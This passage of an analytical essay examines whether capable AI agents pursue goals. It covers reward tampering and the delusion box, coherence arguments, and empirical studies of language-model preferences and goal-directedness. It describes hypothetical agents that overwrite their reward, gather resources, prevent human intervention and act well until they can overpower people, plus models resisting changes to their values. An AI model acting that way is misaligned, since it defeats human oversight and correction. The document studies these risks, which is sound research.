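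Strictly, the argument applies only to an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove it. The result also depends on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton left the reward at 1, the agent would have no reason to protect its own program, although it would still have a reason to protect the box.

The agents that fake all their observations can't watch for threats, whereas the reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and still receive other information about the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent that fakes everything might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. If looking for safety is itself dangerous, it may use the box straight away.

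Caring about survival doesn't always make an agent explore, either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that might delete the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the survival agent considers deletion likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it can't discover whether the danger has passed.

The exception in their paper is an agent that seeks knowledge. It wants its observations to rule out as many possible environments as they can. This is a preference about the future state of its own beliefs, but the agent can't satisfy it by faking its inputs, because it learns nothing about the world outside the box from observations it made up. It therefore has to deal with that world even when nothing threatens it. Ring and Orseau think such an agent may be the best suited to general artificial intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended.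 That doesn't make it safe, because an agent that wants to learn as much as possible would also benefit from more power and equipment.

### Keeping the reward coming

An agent wireheads when it gives itself reward directly. The word alludes to experiments of the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI that took control of its own reward might harm others, because it would have reason to use more resources to keep anything from interrupting the reward.

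Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply this reasoning to a computer that stores its reward in a memory location. Standard reinforcement learning theory places the source of reward outside the environment the agent can act on, but in practice the memory is part of a machine in the agent's world. An agent that wanted the highest total reward over a long future would overwrite the stored value. It would also want to secure electricity and replacement parts and prevent people from intervening. If it expected people to stop it, it might behave well until it could overpower them. Like the register program that accepts five unrewarded periods, it would give up some reward now for a longer run of reward later.

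Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the more detailed argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. We want the agent to make the world better, but its observations fit both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent could test this by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If its reward rises, it has learned that it can ignore the box.

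The paper's argument uses six assumptions, which in plain terms are roughly these:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward.
- It understands what it could gain by testing them, and probably acts on that understanding.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
- The test costs little whichever hypothesis is true.
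- If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough ways to act can probably do it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions explain why the agent would interfere with its reward, and the last two concern whether people could stop it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

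One objection concerns the third assumption. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that designers can avoid self-delusion by defining utility over the agent's model of the environment instead of over its observations. Such an agent has no reason to hold up the sheet of paper because, according to its model, the paper changes only the camera's input. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first.

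Hibbard's design changes what the agent tries to secure, but the agent still has reason to plan. If its utility depends on outcomes in the outside world, it may seek spare parts and electricity to influence those outcomes instead. Hibbard's book treats such behaviour as a separate problem. Hibbard also objects to calling self-protection a "drive" or an "instrumental goal", preferring "unintended instrumental action". That term fits the register program well, since the program would stop buying parts once they no longer increased the number of good periods it expected.

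Another objection is that an agent trained with rewards may not want reward. Someone can know that a drug would give her more pleasure than anything else in her life and still refuse it, because she cares about her family and her work. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is strong enough, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. The comparison is persuasive because we already believe the bear wanted fish. If it had come to enjoy the tricks, taking the fish wouldn't give it what it wanted. Bengio and colleagues answer that an agent that understands its own training would see that a high value in memory explains all its past successes. The agent would then know what caused the reward, but it would act on that knowledge only if it wanted the reward.

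Even an agent that does want reward may have little to gain from extreme measures. Suppose the register program has reached a 99% chance of lasting each period, and five more periods of work would raise this to 99.9%. If it values all future periods equally, the work raises its expected number of good periods from 100 to about 951. If it cares only about the next ten periods, it expects 9.6 good ones if it keeps writing and can get at most five if it does the work. Bengio and colleagues assume that the agent adds up its rewards until the end of time, which makes almost any improvement in security worthwhile. Cohen accepts that the horizon matters, and the interview discusses "myopic" agents as one way to prevent tampering. In the extreme case he describes, an agent considers only its next reward. He says ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns to give correct labels, is arguably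 an example.

### Hunger

Animals also act on the outside world to regulate internal states. In a model published in 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin describe an animal's internal condition by quantities such as blood sugar and body temperature, each with a set point. The animal's drive, D, measures how far these quantities are from their set points. Its reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

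reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose drive is the distance from the set point, and an animal's blood sugar is 4 units too low. A meal that raises it by 3 units gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. If the animal's blood sugar were already at the set point, the same meal would give a reward of 0 − 3 = −3. Food has no value of its own in this model, but a hungry animal usually can't correct the deficit without eating, so an animal that maximizes reward will look for food.

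This seems to give the animal a reason to starve itself so that it can enjoy eating again. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by giving later rewards less weight. For example, each period of delay might reduce a reward's value by 10%. If the animal lets its blood sugar fall by 3 units, it gets a reward of −3. Restoring it one period later is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the animal loses 0.3 overall.

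The same reasoning holds for any series of changes. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight given to a reward one period later, and let Dₜ be the drive at time t. Adding up all the weighted rewards gives

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change D₀, its initial drive, so it maximizes its reward by keeping the weighted sum of its later deviations as small as possible. Its goal, like the register program's, is therefore to keep an internal quantity at a certain value over time.

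Because digestion takes time, the animal in the model also uses taste and smell to estimate how food will affect it. It can therefore find a calorie-free sweetener rewarding even though its blood sugar stays low. This is a mild natural version of the delusion box, and an animal that relied on the sweetener for long would starve.

The model explains why an animal with purely internal needs acts on the outside world, but it doesn't show whether the animal plans. A rat may learn by trial and error to press a lever when it is hungry, and then do so from habit. If the rat learns without pressing the lever that it now gives a shock, and stops pressing it at once, we have better evidence that the rat predicts the result of pressing.

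An animal that can meet its needs from its own body has less reason to search for food. A hibernating bear lives on its fat for months without eating, but only because it ate heavily in the autumn, and it still needs a den where nothing will disturb it.

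## An agent trained on graded results: whether selection supplies the missing premise

Hungry animals look for food because evolution favoured ancestors that did. Selection may similarly make AI systems care about results, if developers reward good results or markets ruin agents that get bad ones. We could then still infer that capable agents will plan for outcomes, but the premise that they care about results would come from how they arise, not from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

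### A force towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what we should expect. Coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a creature actually has, so an observer may be able to describe it as coherent when it isn't. If those preferences and beliefs conflict, the creature has a reason to change.

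Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner will let the other drive off. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to leave once the argument is over.

In her more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes classes he can't attend. Some utility function ranks exactly this series of purchases first. But if the program wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these goals differently in each comparison, it wastes money it wants the user to keep. It therefore has a reason to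 weigh them consistently.

Pressure to become more coherent can come from outside the agent. Its makers may redesign it to stop it from wasting resources, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

The twitching robot is coherent too, so an agent could become more coherent without pursuing outcomes any more than before. Grace guesses that this is rare, because an agent that revises its preferences will probably end up with new ones close to the old. Suppose an agent hasn't settled whether a red ball is worth 10 blue balls, 15, or something in between. If it trades 15 blue balls for a red one, then trades the red one away for 10, it loses 5 blue balls. It could avoid the loss by valuing every red ball at 12 blue ones. It could also come to value that exact sequence of trades for its own sake, but this would be a much stranger change. With a fixed value for red balls, it wastes less and gets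 more of what it originally wanted.

An agent with an unsettled price needn't lose anything, though. The collector who couldn't rank her egg against her album avoided losses by remembering what she had turned down. An agent that did the same with red balls would have no reason to settle on 12.

Grace also considers an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. If it really cares about the day, its own preferences give it no reason to change, but its owner may want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your program then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have spent $2 more than you needed to.

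Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these forces are. She points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. The pizza customer, for example, can't adopt any strict ranking of the three toppings without reversing a preference she has now.

### From weak goals to strong ones

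Shah replied that Grace's argument works if the agent starts out caring about fairly simple things, but that this assumes goal-directedness. Kosoy had likewise read coherence arguments as about agents that already have goals. Shah had been disputing an earlier step, the inference that an agent must care about something because it is superintelligent.

Grace then proposed that an agent weakly has goals if the results of its actions play some part in its decisions, and strongly has goals if it pursues results consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how hard. AI Impacts' summary similarly says that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that already have a minimal amount of it.

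Grace also suggested replacing "imply" with "entail" in the title of Shah's post, because people often say that one thing implies another when the first only makes the second more likely. The post is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Shah was much less confident in the step from intelligence to weak goals. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, wouldn't care about anything, and he doubted that the language model GPT-3 did. Someone suggested that a system that works to make its model of the world consistent would start using any extra memory we connected to it. Shah predicted that a language model given such memory wouldn't use it in any particularly useful way unless people trained it to.

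Shah worries about a system that compares many plans, predicts their consequences, scores them by some simple measure and carries out the best. It would carry out a plan to disempower people if that plan scored highest. Another system could predict the consequences of each plan and explain them to a person, which would be useful without being dangerous in the same way. Either system could be more or less coherent, but Shah thinks this has little to do with whether it would take over the world.

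He has also said that, after writing the post, he came to see deep reinforcement learning as a more likely route to powerful AI, and that this made him expect powerful systems to have goals. That expectation is still based on how people build AI, not on the theorem.

### The exchange of 2026

Yudkowsky made the argument from training in a comment under Shah's post. His example was an agent that trades an apple, a cherry and a banana in a circle, paying a penny for each trade. He said that in practice almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that run in circles, and that evolution selected against them in organisms too. To the objection that an agent could simply prefer histories with circular trades, he answered that training would also eliminate that preference. The comment dates from July 2026 or later, because it cites that month's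 Hugging Face incident, in which, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site.

Byrnes replied that the argument needs two parts. The first must show that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second that a highly competent agent that cares about them will seek power and resources. He agreed that training can support the first part. Developers already train AI systems in this way, he said, especially with verifiable rewards, which they use for tasks such as mathematics and coding. But he thought Yudkowsky's earlier writings had tended to assume the first part without defending it. An agent might, for instance, want to reject all planning and act at random, and it could satisfy this desire perfectly without gathering any resources.

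Another commenter thought the term "coherence arguments" was broad enough to include Yudkowsky's point about training. Byrnes disagreed, because the claim that developers will keep rewarding success at long tasks is a prediction about developers. Whether or not we call it a coherence argument, this prediction needs a different kind of evidence than a money pump provides.

To show how much depends on caring about outcomes, Byrnes imagined a class of pupils trading on a pretend stock market. They want the prices to match their favourite funny numbers, such as 67 and 666, and don't care about ending the lesson with a lot of pretend money. Anyone who did want the money could easily profit from them again and again.

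Someone replied that these pupils would quickly run out of money, leaving the market to people who traded coherently. Suppose a pupil starts with 1,000 in pretend money. She repeatedly buys a share for 67 to get that number on the screen, then sells it for 50. After 55 rounds she has 65 left and can't afford another share.

The reply is right about who controls the prices in the end. But the pupil lost the means to trade only because the rules made trading depend on money, and she never came to care about money. If the teacher gave everyone more money each minute, the funny prices could last the whole lesson. Byrnes answered that, for AI, whether the agent cares about outcomes is the question in dispute.

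Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. Competition between developers, current training methods, or a single careless developer might lead to this. Each of these arguments has counterarguments, and he wants the debate to focus on them.

### What grading can remove

Suppose a program starts each training run with an apple and 30 cents. It can go round the circle of fruit trades ten times, at 3 cents a time, or it can do nothing. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring programs, those that trade in circles are removed when the score is the money left at the end, but they are the only ones kept when the score is the number of trades. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies, as he said, to training that scores later results, but not to selection in general.

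Training also affects only behavior that changes the score. A program that would trade in circles with some fruit it never encountered in training loses no points for it. The same is true of goals. Suppose a program learns to escape from mazes in which the exit is always in the north corner. It gets the same score whether it looks for the exit or just heads north, so we can't tell from its score which it will do in a new maze. Like the bear that came to enjoy its tricks, a trained agent may not want its reward. Levine adds that the difference between an agent's goal and its reward shows especially when conditions change after training, and cites experiments on this by Langosco and colleagues.

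Even a perfect score doesn't show that a program predicts anything. Evolution selected for results, and it produced the knee-jerk reflex.

In the discussion of Shah's post, one commenter described how a chess program might learn to shut down other programs even if it had no information about them. The program stores the positions it explores in memory. If it fills the memory, the operating system may close another program to free up space. The chess program can then explore more positions and play better, so training would reinforce exploring very widely early in the game, until the other programs were gone. The commenter mentioned a real case in which a program evolved to play tic-tac-toe on a board so large that its rivals crashed.

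The chess program in this example acquires resources at the expense of others, which is what people fear from instrumental convergence. But it plans only within the game. If the operating system started closing the chess program itself when memory ran out, the program would keep taking memory until further training removed the habit. Selection for results can produce some of the dangerous behaviour without the kind of agency that people usually blame for it.

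Selection favours prediction more strongly when an agent faces too many situations to store a response for each. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes part of this idea precise. It applies to an agent that learns how somebody has altered its surroundings and then chooses an action. If the agent chooses nearly as well as possible after every alteration in a large family, we can work out an approximate model of causes and effects from its choices.

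For example, suppose an agent wants to cure as many patients as it can, and believes that drug A cures half of them. It believes that drug B cures 20% of patients who lack a certain gene, and we want to know how well it expects B to work in patients who have the gene. We vary the share of patients with the gene and find that the agent switches from A to B when this share reaches 60%. If it expects B to cure a fraction x of these patients, then

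0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6x = 0.5,

so x = 0.7. The proof repeats this trick until it has recovered the whole model.

The theorem covers decisions without a chain of consequences. Richens, Everitt and Abel later proved a related result for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. In their result, the estimate of how the world responds to an agent's actions becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer chains of subgoals. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the chain's length, so making the chain four times as long halves the bound.

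Levine cautions that the original theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it does. The same model could be recovered from a table of all of a planner's choices, but such a table soon becomes too large to store. This gives us good reason to expect training on long and varied tasks to produce systems that predict results, at least during those tasks, but much less reason to expect any particular goal to persist outside them.

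### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how coherent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then used the answers to estimate how likely each model was to choose one outcome over the other.

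With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so they asked about the pairs they expected to be most informative. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². In this description, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x about 84% of the time. The closer these predictions come to the actual choices, the better a single utility function describes the model.

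The fit improved steadily and circular preferences became rarer as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. This held both when the question stated the odds, as in an even chance of $100 or nothing, and when the model had to supply them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average for the possible candidates, weighted by their chances. When the model supplied the odds, the gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes had a correlation of about −0.68 with the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam.

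Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value situations for what they lead to. If a good final result is worth 1 and a bad one 0, a situation that leads to the good result 70% of the time should be worth 0.7. The researchers built 20 small examples with this structure, and larger models fitted the pattern better. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. Of all their results, this comes closest to evidence of planning, because the models' rankings reflect what each situation is likely to lead to. But a system can rank situations by their likely results without acting to bring any of those results about.

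The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing confidence in its choices as a sign of completeness, but an agent indifferent between all 500 outcomes would satisfy that axiom. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" also hides gaps in a model's preferences. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, testing both orders gives a preference of 50%. The model might be indifferent or have no view, and only a test like the collector's extra dollar could distinguish the two.

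Coherence at one moment also does not carry over to later moments. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which each further month of delay matters less than the one before. Larger models' answers fitted such curves better and a constant monthly discount worse.

Suppose a delay of t months divides the value of a sum by 1 + 0.5t. Then $1,300 next month is worth about $867, so the agent prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,000 is worth about $143 and the $1,300 about $173, so it prefers to wait for the $1,300. An agent that kept using this formula would choose the later payment a year in advance and then pay to switch to the earlier one when it came due.

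Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting in a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that their preferences don't depend entirely on the "A or B" format. But the models only answered questions, so the test doesn't show whether they would act on those preferences.

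A model may also give conflicting answers when asked in different ways. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny such a preference if asked directly. We can't tell from either answer how the model would act if it had to distribute medicine.

Mazeika and colleagues' results on power count against a simple link from coherence to power-seeking. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. The models' utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power, but the correlation did not increase with capability, whereas coherence did. More capable models generally disfavored coercive power. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

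A program could pass most of these tests with a list of 500 numbers. It would look up the numbers for the two outcomes and print the letter of the outcome with the higher one. For a lottery, it would multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add the results. Its choices would never form a cycle, even though it did no planning. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple statistical method could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and that it worked better in larger models. This suggests that the models compute something like a value for each outcome, but not that they use it to choose actions outside such questions.

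### A mouse and its cheese

Researchers measure goal-directedness separately, from a system's behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. This resembles Fernandez's test, but uses a particular set of policies instead of the shortest program.

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness measures how well a given utility function predicts a system's behavior. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, the method selects the most random policy that reaches it, since this adds as few other assumptions as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness. The score is how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the system's behavior than random guessing does.

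Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and can smell which way the cheese is. If it turns towards the cheese with probability q, its score for the goal of getting cheese is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A mouse that turns at random scores 0, one that turns toward the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28, and one that always turns toward it scores 1. A mouse that always turns away also scores 1 in the simple version without a sign, because we can predict its turns equally well from the position of the cheese.

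The score depends on which goal we test. The twitching robot chooses between twitching and holding still at each of three steps. If the utility function rewards only the robot's exact sequence of actions, the robot scores 3, the maximum. If the utility function depends only on which room the robot is in, and the robot can't leave the room, it scores 0. So we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can use the measure, just as we do with the theorem.

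*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises similar difficulties for ordinary goals. A mouse seeking cheese might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. If there is no cheese, all behaviour scores 0. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. These difficulties are part of the paper's argument that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

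Experiments can tell some possible goals apart. If the cheese was always in the north corner, a mouse that went straight there would get full marks for both "reach the cheese" and "go north". If we move the cheese south and the mouse follows it, only "reach the cheese" still predicts what it does. We have to choose which goals to test, but we still learn something real about the mouse.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid testing one goal at a time by asking whether a policy looks more like a near-optimal policy for a randomly chosen goal or like a random policy. In one version, they put rewards in only a few places, so that an agent usually has to look several steps ahead to reach them. If near-optimal and random policies are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of being near-optimal, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.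 In small simulated worlds, the best predictor was how often a policy stayed in the same place, since near-optimal policies tended to avoid doing so.

Xu and Rivera also tried a version of this on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and other copies with feedback on a single random token in each text. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart from their internal activity, and still could when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the form of feedback affects a model's internal activity, but not that the copies differ in how far they plan, because feedback on one random token is very different from a reward that the agent must plan to reach.

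*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a less successful attempt to find goals inside networks. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for this to work. However, they looked at raw weights. Mazeika and colleagues and Xu and Rivera had some success with internal activity, so goals may still leave detectable traces.

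The same paper describes a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues for separating willingness from ability in language models. They measure a model's abilities in controlled settings, then compare its behaviour on a task with the best it could do given those abilities. Suppose a model completes each of two steps 90% of the time when we test them separately. If combining them adds no difficulty, it should complete both 81% of the time. If it completes both only 50% of the time, it may not be using its full abilities to reach the goal, or combining the steps may be harder than it looks. The result therefore depends on how well we have measured the abilities.

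### Swapping the buttons

To find coherence without planning, we would have to test one system for both. Suppose a model ranks the 500 outcomes and many lotteries over them without violating the axioms. We then give it two buttons, one that brings about an outcome it ranks high and another for an outcome it ranks low. We don't ask it which outcome it prefers or tell it which button to press.

If the agent regularly presses the button for the outcome it prefers, we tell it that someone has swapped the wires. A system that chooses by predicted results should change buttons at once, without further training. We also ask it what each button now does and which outcome it prefers. If it answers correctly, ranks the outcomes as before and still presses the old button, its preferences over those outcomes are coherent but don't control what it does.

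A system that changes buttons might have stored a separate response for each arrangement of the wires, so we would need to test it on arrangements unlike any in its training. We would also need to check that it wasn't following a learned instruction, such as to act on whatever preference it had just stated. A system that didn't change buttons might care which button it pressed and still plan well for other things.

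Someone who makes the Allais choices would switch buttons as soon as she heard about the wires, even though no utilities for sums of money fit her preferences.
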